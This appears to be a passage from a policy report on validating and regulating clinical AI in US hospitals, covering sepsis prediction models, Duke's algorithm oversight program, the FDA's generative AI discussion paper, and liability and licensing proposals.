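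COMPOSER is also only partly local, because its developers trained it on patients from both San Diego and Emory, as *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* explains. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a later version, in which the developers added a large language model that evaluates other diagnoses, such as heart failure or a blood clot in the lung, when COMPOSER's prediction is uncertain.

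The largest study is of the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed. The 2022 study covered more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals. It found that sepsis patients were 18 percent less likely to die when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when a clinician did not. Every hospital had the alert, so the study does not compare outcomes with and without TREWS.

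The clinicians decided when to respond, and their reasons may have affected survival. A doctor on a quiet shift has time to confirm the alert and to notice other problems. A doctor whose patient is dying of cancer may ignore the alert because treatment would be futile. Either situation would make a prompt response look more effective than it was. The researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were, but medical records contain little information about how busy the doctor was.

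Randomized trials would avoid this problem, but they are scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine learning alerts in emergency care, and only three measured treatment or patient outcomes after hospitals began using the alerts. One of the three was a randomized trial at a single center in Thailand. With the alert, 68 percent of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 percent without it. This is stronger evidence than any from the American centers that an alert speeds up treatment, although faster antibiotics don't guarantee fewer deaths.

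Hospitals without a research university have built sepsis models too. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) describes a model that staff at a 255-bed community hospital built using six clinical variables and 10,792 past hospitalizations, 339 of them with sepsis. The model had an AUC of about 0.85, similar to Epic's second version at Oregon. The hospital used it to screen every inpatient, and sepsis deaths there fell.

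### How TREWS became a commercial product

A 285-bed non-teaching hospital was using TREWS by late 2017, judging by the dates in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study of clinicians there. Bayesian Health later commercialized the system. The FDA cleared the company's version on April 30, 2026, more than eight years after the hospital started using TREWS.

The long interval was not unusual. Many sepsis tools have operated without FDA review as general decision-support software, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). The FDA's 2022 guidance, however, treated software for time-critical decisions as a medical device.

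Bayesian Health used the 510(k) route and compared its product with Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool that the FDA had authorized earlier through the De Novo route. The ImmunoScore combines up to 22 inputs into a single score for a doctor who already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports that it had an AUC of 0.81 in validation on patients from outside hospitals, and that 18.2 percent of patients in the highest of its four risk groups died, compared with none in the lowest. Bayesian Health's software uses 115 core inputs and monitors every adult patient continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Bayesian Health (2026) called it the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to get 510(k) clearance, a narrower claim than CIDRAP's headline about the first AI-based warning system.

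The company tested the software on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, and doctors reviewed the possible cases to decide who had sepsis. According to the company's summary, which the FDA published with the clearance letter, the software flagged 185 of 233 sepsis patients, or 79.4 percent, and did not flag 89.5 percent of the others. That is 24 sepsis patients flagged, 6 missed and about 100 false alarms per 1,000 encounters. Of the individual flags, 11.7 percent were correct.

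The company had set a target in advance that the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval would exceed 80 percent for both measures. The interval for sepsis patients ran from 74.2 to 84.6 percent, so the software missed the target, but the FDA cleared it on the totality of the evidence. The test also counted a flag as correct if it came within the 24 hours surrounding the onset of sepsis, which apparently includes some flags raised after sepsis had begun. The results are respectable for software that screens everyone, but FDA review in this case was less demanding than people sometimes imagine. The summary includes evidence of accuracy but none that patients live longer.

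FDA review let outsiders see how the software performed, including the target it missed, and required the company to plan how it would monitor the product and tell users about its performance. A hospital-built model may lack both. The FDA database lists no predetermined change control plan for the product, so the company may have to file again before it changes the algorithm significantly. A hospital that uses its own model under enforcement discretion can retrain it without telling anyone.

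The FDA has also reviewed other kinds of sepsis tools. In November 2025, it cleared a submission for IntelliSep, a blood test that assesses sepsis risk from how cells change shape, according to the FDA entry for the test.

A rule for models used only by their maker could have covered TREWS while Johns Hopkins ran it on its own patients. The rule would have covered the non-teaching hospital only if it extended to other hospitals in the developer's health system or to its partners. It would have stopped applying once Bayesian Health sold the software to other hospitals, because TREWS was then an ordinary commercial device. But the sale did not suddenly change the risk to patients, and the most informative study of the system dates from before the clearance. A bill would have to specify when a developer must apply to the FDA.

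### Whether local development made the difference

The three academic models generally have better published accuracy than Epic's, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge for version 2. COMPOSER's AUC is about 0.94. But the figures are hard to compare because they come from different patients, definitions of sepsis and time windows. Data from Emory's patients helped to train COMPOSER, and Emory's hospitals later ran Epic's version 2 with an AUC of 0.90. A different definition of sepsis could explain the gap between 0.94 and 0.90.

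The commentary that contrasts Epic's first model with TREWS warns against naming a single cause, since the two differed in training data, target, setting and institutional support. It gives the most weight to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS. That seems plausible, but vendors can also involve nurses in design, and a hospital's data team may not involve them.

Researchers tested Duke's model, Sepsis Watch, on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, and found AUCs between 0.91 and 0.96. This result is evidence against the idea that a model works best where it was built, and Sepsis Watch performed far better at outside hospitals than Epic's first model did.

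Most of the reduction in deaths may come from having some alert and a team that responds to it, rather than from the particular model. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies of emergency department alerts of all kinds and found a 19 percent lower risk of death where hospitals used them, about the same as the figures for COMPOSER and TREWS. The pooled figure may be too high, because hospitals are more likely to publish successes than failures.

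The case for local validation is much stronger. Version 2 of Epic's model needed very different cutoffs at four hospitals, and the first version's performance ranged from poor to fairly good at the same sites. A hospital could learn how well the software worked and which cutoff to use only by testing it on its own patients. That would also be true of a model from Duke or San Diego, however well it worked there.

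An academic center could isolate the effect of local development by running its own model and a vendor's silently on the same patients, then having doctors who cannot see either score decide who had sepsis. Running two models at once is technically feasible, since Epic's old version ran silently beside the new one at four health systems. A larger trial would be needed to learn which model saves more lives. It would randomly assign the two models to different wards or hospitals and have nurses respond to both in the same way.

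## How academic medical centers check their own models

Any framework less strict than device law would leave much of the testing to the centers. Duke University's health system, which built Sepsis Watch, has one of the best-documented processes for such testing. Since 2021, a committee there has reviewed the algorithms used in patient care.

### From registration to retirement at Duke

Duke calls the program Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. The medical school and the health system run it together, and it covers tools Duke buys as well as those it builds, according to Duke Health. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reported that the program was managing 52 models. A main committee and three specialized subcommittees do the work, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for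 Clinical Algorithm Oversight*.

A team starts by registering its model, as required for any electronic algorithm that may affect patient care. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* lists clear ownership and early alignment with the FDA's processes among the benefits. A hospital without a register may not know how many models it is running, or whom to warn when its laboratory buys a new analyzer.

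The model then goes through four phases, which Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, define as follows:

1. **Model development.** The team builds the model and tests it on past records.
2. **Silent evaluation.** The model runs on live data from real wards, but the clinical teams get no alerts.
3. **Effectiveness evaluation.** A small group of users gets the model. The team compares its performance, and how far people use it, with an existing standard.
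4. **General deployment.** The model becomes part of ordinary work on a larger scale, and the team monitors it for drift.

Suppose Duke were reviewing the readmission score, and on old records it had flagged 8 of every 15 patients who were later readmitted. In the silent phase, the model would run every morning for a few months and store its flags where no doctor or nurse could see them. Tests on old records can overstate a model's accuracy. Billing staff may add a diagnosis a week after the patient goes home, so a model trained on the finished record has learned from information that will be missing on the morning of discharge. If the live model flagged only 5 of every 15, the team would find out before any nurse had acted on a flag.

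The hospital can also measure the model's accuracy best during the silent phase, because nurses' calls have not yet changed which patients are readmitted. A hospital with 45 readmissions a month would need to run the model silently for a little over two months to estimate the share of readmissions it catches, to within 10 percentage points. It would then need another 30 days to see whether the last patients return.

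Duke's reviewers look for results from live data before clinicians see any output. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft for the program's fast track, lists the evidence a team might supply. This evidence includes a check of the tool on a small, representative group of patients, for instance by reading their charts, and an account of missing data. The team also assesses how a false alarm, a missed case or, with a language model, an invented statement could affect patients. Users get training and a fact sheet.

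The team also writes a monitoring plan that lists measures of performance, fairness and impact, explains why the team chose them, and recommends how often to check them. The plan includes criteria for updating or retiring the tool. It is sensible to ask for those criteria before launch, because a department that relies on a tool will be reluctant to stop using it.

Duke asks for a record of any change to a model's inputs, interface, threshold or intended use that might affect how the FDA would regulate it. Adding wristband data to the readmission score would be such a change. Duke also asks for any final plans or agreements to commercialize its algorithms elsewhere. The committee may require an ethics board to approve a study protocol before clinical use.

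Once a model is in use, the team has to show that it is still worth using. Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) calls for a current monitoring report on accuracy, clinical impact and adoption, along with another small check on patients.

These two drafts set no minimum accuracy or number of patients. Reviewers can therefore treat a model for a rare disease differently from a readmission score, but outsiders can't tell what would make a model fail review. Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directs the program, gives only a general standard in Duke University's *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, saying "we do not move forward" if it is unclear whether a tool helps or if it creates more risk than benefit. The count of 52 covers models under management in 2022, but a count of the models Duke refused or withdrew would be better evidence of how strict the review is.

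Bias is a weak point, at Duke and everywhere else. Gadhoumi and colleagues, most of whom work at Duke, reviewed 35 studies of ways to reduce bias in clinical algorithms, published up to November 2022. Most of the studies reported success, but all of them used past data and none tested a method in a clinical setting. This kind of testing corresponds to the first of Duke's four phases. If the silent phase shows that the readmission score works worse for Black patients, the team can retrain the model, but they have little evidence about which fix will work on the wards.

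### Stanford and Wisconsin

Stanford Health Care puts more weight on whether the hospital can act on a prediction. Its data science team calls its assessments FURM, for fair, useful and reliable models. The team simulates what would happen if the hospital adopted a model with its current staff. If nurses have time to phone only 10 patients a day, flagging an eleventh doesn't help, even if the flag is accurate. The team also projects costs, reviews the ethics and recommends a monitoring plan. Of six projects it described in 2024, two had moved to planning and implementation. That suggests the process filters out some projects, though projects can also stall for lack of funding.

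Stanford also has software that connects researchers' models to the live record system, so a clinician can trigger a prediction by clicking a button. *DEPLOYR* describes a trial in which 12 models silently predicted the results of laboratory tests. Their accuracy on live data differed from the estimates based on past records, which is a good reason for any hospital to include the silent phase.

In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, the University of Wisconsin's health system reports that by 2022 it had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. These included models for sepsis, falls and opioid abuse. The decision not to deploy shows that the committee can reject an application. Wisconsin counts a tool as retired only when it no longer needs it, and puts removal for errors or poor performance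 in a separate category, so the two retirements are not evidence that it removes bad models. Applications older than the governance process went through an abbreviated version of it.

All of these accounts come from the centers' own staff, who had some choice about what to publish. They show that a center can build a serious process, but they give less evidence of how often that process catches a model that would have harmed patients.

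### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 annual survey of information technology for the journal Health Affairs. They found that 65 percent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44 percent had tested them for bias. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, as were hospitals with more money.

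In the 2024 survey, the share of hospitals using predictive models rose to 71 percent, according to the federal health IT office. About four in five of those hospitals reported evaluating their models for accuracy, and about three in four for bias. That would be a large improvement in one year, though some of it may come from differences in how the two analyses counted the answers. About 86 percent of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive models, compared with about 37 percent of independent hospitals.

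The hospitals reported their own practices, and a "test" could be anything from an afternoon's work in a spreadsheet to three months of running a model silently. The figures therefore probably overstate how many hospitals test models as thoroughly as Duke describes. They still support one part of Gottlieb's case, since hospitals that build models seem more likely to check them.

Not all academic centers are as advanced as Duke. The Association of American Medical Colleges, which represents US medical schools and nearly 500 academic health systems and teaching hospitals, gave figures for its members in a letter to the health department. In fiscal year 2024, 25 percent reported that they had fully integrated predictive analytics into patient care, and 23 percent had fully integrated AI diagnostics (AAMC, 2026). These figures aren't directly comparable to the 71 percent, because full integration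 is a stricter measure than use.

### Califf's warning and the centers' own doubts

The 2025 JAMA Summit report, from a meeting on AI that the medical journal convened, included Robert Califf's warning that no US health system could validate an AI algorithm once it is in use. The report also called for better methods of measuring how AI tools affect patients' health, and for national data infrastructure to support that work.

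Califf's warning seems too strong if taken literally. Researchers measured the accuracy of Epic's second sepsis model at four health systems while doctors and nurses there were using it. But that research project covered only one model and had a long list of authors. Califf is much closer to right if validation means that a center with 52 models must do something similar for each of them, repeat it as patients and practice change, and show that patients do better, which usually takes a comparison group.

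The centers' own statements are closer to Gottlieb's view than one might expect. AAMC told the department that its members have trouble measuring how well AI tools perform relative to their cost. Members are still developing their governance, and they pay for legal advice, testing, staff training, data security and continued monitoring before they know whether a tool is worth the expense. AAMC asked the department to support research on monitoring, including ways to detect drift.

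The letter cited a study in which 91 percent of models degraded over time. Clinical models need monitoring regardless of that figure, but it is less alarming than it looks in the letter. The study used data from transportation, finance and weather as well as health care, so it doesn't estimate how many clinical models degrade.

The American Medical Informatics Association, whose members work on health data and software, wrote to the department on the same day. AMIA (2026) named weak governance structures and insufficient infrastructure among the barriers to using AI in clinical care. It asked for funding to implement AI and for oversight that matches the risk.

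AAMC wrote that states had stepped in because there was no federal regulatory framework, and that health systems operating in several states now face different standards and penalties. This overlooks device law, which already applies to some of the software, but it probably reflects how hospital lawyers see the situation. The association also complained that courts haven't settled who is liable when a doctor relies on AI and a patient is harmed. It suggested that states could divide fault among developers, electronic health record companies and clinicians, as happens in aviation when automation fails. That would help a hospital less with a model it built itself, because the hospital would be both the developer and the care provider.

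The letter contains no request for a separate framework for academic centers, but it predates Gottlieb's article by eight months, so its absence doesn't mean the centers would oppose one. A month after the letter, Duke released *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper that drew on a workshop with outside experts. In it, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) asked policymakers to clarify what regulators expect, create incentives for hospitals to build safety infrastructure, and let institutions share information. Economou runs Duke's oversight program, so even a center with far more capacity than most is unsure what the government wants from it.

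### The laboratories that never opened

A few years ago, it seemed that outsiders might do some of the testing. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a nonprofit whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient advocates. At the end of 2023, its leaders proposed a national network of assurance laboratories to test AI tools before hospitals bought them. CHAI later spoke of about 30 laboratories, spread across the country so that their data would reflect different populations. Some might have been at academic medical centers. Biden administration officials said the FDA lacked the staff and money to do the testing, and they promoted the idea until they left office.

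The plan lacked answers to basic questions from the start, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. In October 2024, about 80 people from member organizations met in Las Vegas and were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay, and how hospitals with little funding would get the results. Meanwhile, Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year. Placing the laboratories at academic centers also raised intellectual property problems, because a company might have had to hand its model to an institution that was building a competitor.

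Anderson now calls the laboratories a mistake. He said CHAI had expected doctors and nurses to care most about testing models before purchase, but learned that they wanted help monitoring them afterwards. In early 2025, one of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him that overseeing a handful of models already cost it millions of dollars a year. CHAI dropped the laboratories at about that time but didn't announce the change of direction until June.

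Political opposition added to CHAI's problems. Republican lawmakers questioned the FDA's involvement in June 2024, and two federal officials left CHAI's board the next month. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, and FDA Commissioner Makary accused CHAI of acting as a "quasi-regulatory" body and promised not to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition. The October criticism can't have caused CHAI to give up on the laboratories, because it had done so months earlier. The change of administration may have contributed, since a network without federal backing would have had even fewer paying customers.

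Anderson's explanation is consistent with the unanswered question about money, but it is also the most favorable to CHAI. An executive who worked closely with CHAI told Fierce Healthcare that the group had rushed to promise specific products before its members agreed on what they needed.

Several smaller efforts have taken the laboratories' place. CHAI now steers hospitals toward companies that sell software for tracking AI tools. One partner, BeeKeeper AI, comes close to the original idea by running vendors' heart failure algorithms on patient data from the Icahn and Morehouse medical schools. The American Heart Association is working on a laboratory for predictive models of heart disease. The accreditation body URAC and the Consumer Technology Association announced certification programs in 2025.

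For hospitals, the most important replacement may be the guidance that CHAI wrote with the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals. According to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, it recommends that hospitals manage AI based on risk, set up multidisciplinary governance teams, protect data, be open with patients and monitor tools continuously. The guidance is voluntary, but if the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation, most hospitals would have to follow it without any act of Congress, because many rely on accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments.

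None of this has produced much evidence about whether the tools work. *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, December 2, 2026) reported that Anderson considers the lack of such evidence a bigger obstacle than policy.

### Can a center judge its own model?

The people who review a model at Duke work for the institution that built it. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* names a vice dean of the medical school and a senior technology official of the health system as its leaders. This can cause trouble even when reviewers are honest, because a reviewer may know the model's developer, need that person's help soon, and know that the university hopes to license the model. A university review allowed Duke's cancer trials to resume despite errors in the formulas, which shows that a good reputation and plenty of statisticians do not guarantee a sound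 review.

In *The New Gravity*, Akbarialiabad, Grada and colleagues (2026) argue that academic centers should act as independent evaluators of clinical AI because companies answer to investors and product deadlines. They concede that nonprofit status doesn't guarantee independence. Centers would need open funding arrangements, controls on conflicts of interest, access to data and the right to publish unfavorable results. These safeguards mostly address pressure from an outside sponsor. A center judging its own model has no such sponsor, and the right to publish unfavorable results is only useful if someone at the center wants to publish them.

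The FDA also relies heavily on evidence from interested parties, as defenders of self-review can point out. Bayesian Health ran the study behind its own clearance, but an agency with no stake in the product judged the results, and the public could see that they had missed the company's target. A hospital's internal review includes neither outside judgment nor public results unless the hospital chooses to add them.

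Research ethics boards offer a better defense. Hospitals have reviewed their own studies on patients for decades, and Akbarialiabad and colleagues propose AI committees with similar authority. But those boards work under federal rules. A board must have at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution, and members may not vote on studies in which they have a conflict of interest. Federal officials can inspect its records. Congress could apply the same rules to AI committees fairly cheaply, and could also require centers to publish the models they refused or withdrew. For the riskiest models, a second center could run the silent test, which would revive part of CHAI's plan without a national network.

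Cost is a harder problem. Suppose oversight of five models costs $2 million a year, or $400,000 each, which is in line with what Anderson heard. If a center using the readmission score discharges 3,600 patients a year, and the nurses' calls prevent 4 readmissions per 100 discharges, that is 144 prevented readmissions, at about $2,800 each for oversight alone. With the same oversight costs, a community hospital with 360 discharges would prevent about 14, at nearly $28,000 each. A smaller hospital would have less of some oversight work to do, but most of the validation work would not decrease.

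A center can spend less on oversight by matching the depth of review to a model's risk. Duke's fast track seems to attempt this, and monitoring software might reduce the labor further. Oversight can also save money if it stops a hospital from paying for tools that don't work. AAMC noted that the market is full of expensive niche products and that some organizations respond by trying to build their own, which takes specialized staff and a large investment. If a framework required Duke's full process for every model, only the richest centers might be able to build any.

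That would widen a gap the surveys already show. Independent hospitals use fewer models, and a law for academic centers would not directly help them. Supporters could reasonably hope that other hospitals will benefit from the centers' expensive early work, much as Summa Health did when researchers tested Duke's sepsis model at its emergency departments, but those hospitals can reuse only part of that work. The textbook chapter *Evaluation and Monitoring* warns that a model validated only at academic centers in the Northeast may not perform adequately at a safety-net hospital with different patients. Each hospital still has to test the model on its own data, and those with the least money would need someone else to pay for the testing.

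## Competing plans for overseeing clinical AI in 2026

Gottlieb's proposal was one of several. In 2026 the FDA was asking the public how to regulate devices that use generative AI, doctors' groups were trying to limit doctors' liability, and academics and think tanks had plans of their own. Most of these plans are about products that companies sell, so their implications for hospital-built models are not obvious.

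### The FDA's two scales

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images. The readmission score isn't generative, because it only turns facts from the record into a probability. But a hospital could adapt a company's language model to read the discharge notes and write the doctor a short assessment, and the FDA is asking about that kind of tool.

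The FDA's discussion paper is not binding. The agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the paper's ideas fit within its existing legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA issued an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and key guidance came years later.

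The FDA's main idea is to rate each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, and Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A hospital's discharge tool might move up the first scale like this:

| Level | What the discharge tool does |
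|---|---|
| Information that directs nothing | Shows the doctor a 27 percent risk of readmission |
| Information that directs an action | Tells the nurse to phone the patient within two days |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | Prepares a change to the patient's heart failure drugs for the doctor to approve |
| Fully autonomous action | Changes the drugs itself |

The FDA's example of the lowest level is a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event, so a tool that shows only a readmission risk would probably start there too. An error usually does limited harm, such as a missed or unnecessary phone call from a nurse. The tool therefore belongs near the low-risk corner of the grid.

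The same hospital might also build a chatbot that texts diabetic patients after they go home and tells them how to adjust their long-acting insulin. The chatbot only gives information, but that information directs how patients inject themselves, and a wrong dose can kill. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a blog post from a consultancy for device makers, the FDA places advice on insulin doses high on the grid and advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy low.

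A developer can't lower the rating by avoiding the word "should". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. The FDA would also consider where a conversation is likely to lead; for example, a chat that begins with general facts about insulin could reach a dose within five messages.

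The two scales could handle urgency better than the decision-support exemption does. Under the January guidance, a score that predicts deterioration within 24 hours is a device, while a score for the risk of death within a year probably gets enforcement discretion. On the grid, both would count as only informing the doctor, but the urgent one would rank higher for harm. The FDA could then ask for somewhat more evidence about the urgent score instead of putting the two in separate regulatory categories. The agency has raised the grid only for generative AI, but the idea doesn't seem to depend on how the software produces its output.

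Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid matches the three existing device classes. The agency also leaves open which generative functions are devices, which is often the most important question for a hospital.

### Evidence before and after launch

The FDA is considering a way of testing these products that resembles how doctors are tested. A developer would first test the finished product on many cases. Innolitics lists ten areas for this stage, including whether the product recognizes an emergency, stays within its purpose, calculates doses correctly and works equally well for different patient groups. The developer would then confirm the results under clinical conditions, with options ranging from past patients' data to a randomized trial. One option, shadow deployment, is what Duke calls silent evaluation.

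In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, Lenz (2026) observes that these stages are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. Lenz thinks the FDA skipped the earlier question of how a developer should specify what a product with variable outputs is supposed to do. Without that specification, it is hard to decide what counts as passing.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for more monitoring afterwards. Suppose a hospital runs its note-reading tool silently on 300 discharges and finds no dangerous errors. The true rate could still be about 1 percent, because a tool with that rate would show no errors in 300 cases about 5 percent of the time. At 3,600 discharges, that would be about 36 dangerous errors a year. Ruling them out before launch would take a much longer test. Monitoring would probably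 reveal them after launch, but only after some had affected real patients.

Innolitics strongly favors the exchange, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version of the product and one group of patients, and that paying for it can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. These points are fair, though the consultancy's clients would benefit from the change. Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it, since the agency has offered similar flexibility for other devices and then been reluctant to use it. Lenz also thinks the FDA may need new authority for some of the monitoring, which would be a reason to go to Congress unrelated to hospitals.

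### Hospitals in the FDA's plan

The accounts by Covington, Crowell and Hall Render describe what manufacturers and sponsors would do. None mentions a separate track for a hospital that builds a tool for its own patients, although Crowell advises academic medical centers that research such tools to consider commenting. A hospital that counts as a manufacturer would presumably face the same expectations as a company. According to Crowell, the FDA wants to work with health care institutions, among other groups, on methods of testing and monitoring. Hall Render advises organizations that use these tools to plan for local validation and incident reporting.

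Academic centers are well placed to do some of what the FDA describes because they have the patients and the records, and the better-equipped ones already test models silently. They would have more trouble providing independent graders. According to Innolitics, the experts who grade a product's answers should be independent of both the sponsor and the developer of the underlying model. A center's own cardiologists would probably not qualify to grade a tool that its data team built. Two centers could grade each other's tools, though, and the FDA would also consider a language model as the grader if it met the same standard of independence.

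A hospital that adapts a company's language model also has to worry about updates, because the company could change the model at any time. The FDA would expect the hospital to test the finished tool, not only the model inside it. To help, the FDA suggests a voluntary master file, in which the company would confidentially give the agency information about its training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. With the company's permission, the hospital could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the contents. The file would do little for a hospital that never applies for clearance, which is just as exposed to unannounced updates.

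### The main camps in the comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

Device makers had set out much of their position in late 2025, when the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in use. Their trade groups urged the agency to rely on the quality system rules that manufacturers already follow, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. They opposed monitoring requirements that would apply to every device, while patients asked for stronger reporting, MedTech Dive reported. The manufacturers' argument is stronger for fixed software than for generative AI. The quality rules require new verification when a device's design changes after release,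 as Lenz explains, but a generative product's performance can drift without a design change.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, accepts using the two scales to decide how much evidence and monitoring a device needs, but opposes using them to determine its legal class or route to market. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, but warns against sharp boundaries because companies would design products to stay just inside the easier category. These requests partly conflict, since companies can design around a boundary only if they know where it is. The FDA could reduce the problem by raising its requirements gradually within each level.

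The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also dislikes testing for "competency", which suggests a general, humanlike ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. It wants the FDA to decide first whether a function is a device at all, taking account of the exclusions in the Cures Act. Use in a hospital would not by itself make software a device or exempt it from being one. The Chamber's members include device makers, language model companies and health systems, which have different interests when something goes wrong.

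The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, called for oversight that matches the risk. Device makers and the Chamber could agree with that, but they are less likely to agree with the provider groups that want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups argue a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. In December 2025, the American Hospital Association (AHA) had similarly asked the FDA for risk-based standards for "vendors and developers".

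This position is reasonable for a tool that a hospital buys, because the hospital usually can't see the training data or the code and may not learn of failures at other hospitals. But the maker can't evaluate everything either. Epic's second sepsis model needed very different cutoffs at four health systems, and finding those cutoffs required data from each system's own patients.

### When the hospital is the developer

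The provider groups argue that a tool's maker is best equipped to evaluate it and should be responsible for it. That argument works against a hospital that builds its own tool, because the hospital is then the maker. An academic center could hardly ask the FDA to be strict with developers and ask Congress to be lenient with the center's own development, unless it had another reason to think its patients were safe. It might have one, since its staff can see what happens to patients after the model makes a prediction, which a vendor often can't.

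An FDA advisory panel on generative AI also struggled to decide whether responsibility lay with manufacturers or with the health systems that deploy the products, RAPS reported. Some members doubted that the FDA should be involved at all, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. One member, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo, thought local governance was probably more important than national governance because values are often local.

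On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a liability framework for clinical AI that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The framework also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the framework as building on the AMA's earlier guidance on how organizations should govern clinical AI. The AMA argues that patients are safe only if everyone involved is accountable for their own part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

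Suppose the insulin chatbot recommends a dangerous dose that injures a patient. A court sets the damages at $1 million and assigns 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to the hospital for failing to monitor the chatbot, and 20 percent to the doctor who enrolled the patient. The hospital's share is $300,000 if it bought the chatbot and $800,000 if it built it. If it built the chatbot and also employs the doctor, it would probably pay the full $1 million. States divide damages differently, but a hospital that builds a tool generally takes on a risk that it could have left partly with a vendor.

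The patient may also find it harder to win. People injured by a defective product can often sue the seller without proving that it was careless, but courts generally treat hospitals as service providers, so a patient would usually have to prove negligence. How far product law covers software is unsettled anyway, and the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) describes the area of liability as complex and still evolving. A hospital's testing records could become important evidence that it took care, or that its staff knew about a weakness and used the tool regardless. A hospital's lawyers might therefore prefer to keep fewer records, so a statute that requires testing should probably also specify which records a court may see.

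Bettelheim (2026) reported that doctors want a shield from liability for AI mistakes. In the insulin case, if the doctor were completely shielded, someone else would have to pay the $200,000 or the patient would go without it. If the hospital had built the tool, it would be the only other party that could pay.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

David Blumenthal, a former federal coordinator for health IT, and Bakul Patel, who once led the FDA's work on digital health, would treat generative AI more like a doctor than a device. According to Innolitics, the FDA used their 2026 JAMA Health Forum article as a source for its testing plan. An AI tool would go through stages similar to a doctor's medical training, licensing exam, supervised practice, periodic reevaluation and public reporting of some performance information. RAPS reports that the FDA could certify the tools, or that a public-private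 national review board could have the power to certify and decertify them.

The FDA usually requires a developer to show that a product is safe and effective for very specific purposes. Harvard Business Review's *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (2024) argues that this will not work for generative AI. A language model can respond to almost any medical question, so nobody can test every use. Nobody can test everything a doctor needs to know either, so doctors are tested on a sample of it and then observed at work.

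A viewpoint in JAMA Internal Medicine reached a similar conclusion in November 2025. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarizes its argument that general-purpose language models already in clinical use probably meet the definition of a medical device but remain largely unregulated. The viewpoint also argues that licensing would be more agile than device review.

The main objection is that an exam may reveal less about software than about a person. A doctor who can manage a complicated case of kidney failure can almost certainly read a drug label, so examiners don't need to check both. A language model may do well on the hard question and fail the easy one. It may also have seen the exam questions in its training data, which the FDA acknowledges is a problem with public tests. And a faulty model can harm more patients than a bad doctor, because it can make the same mistake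 in hundreds of hospitals on the same day.

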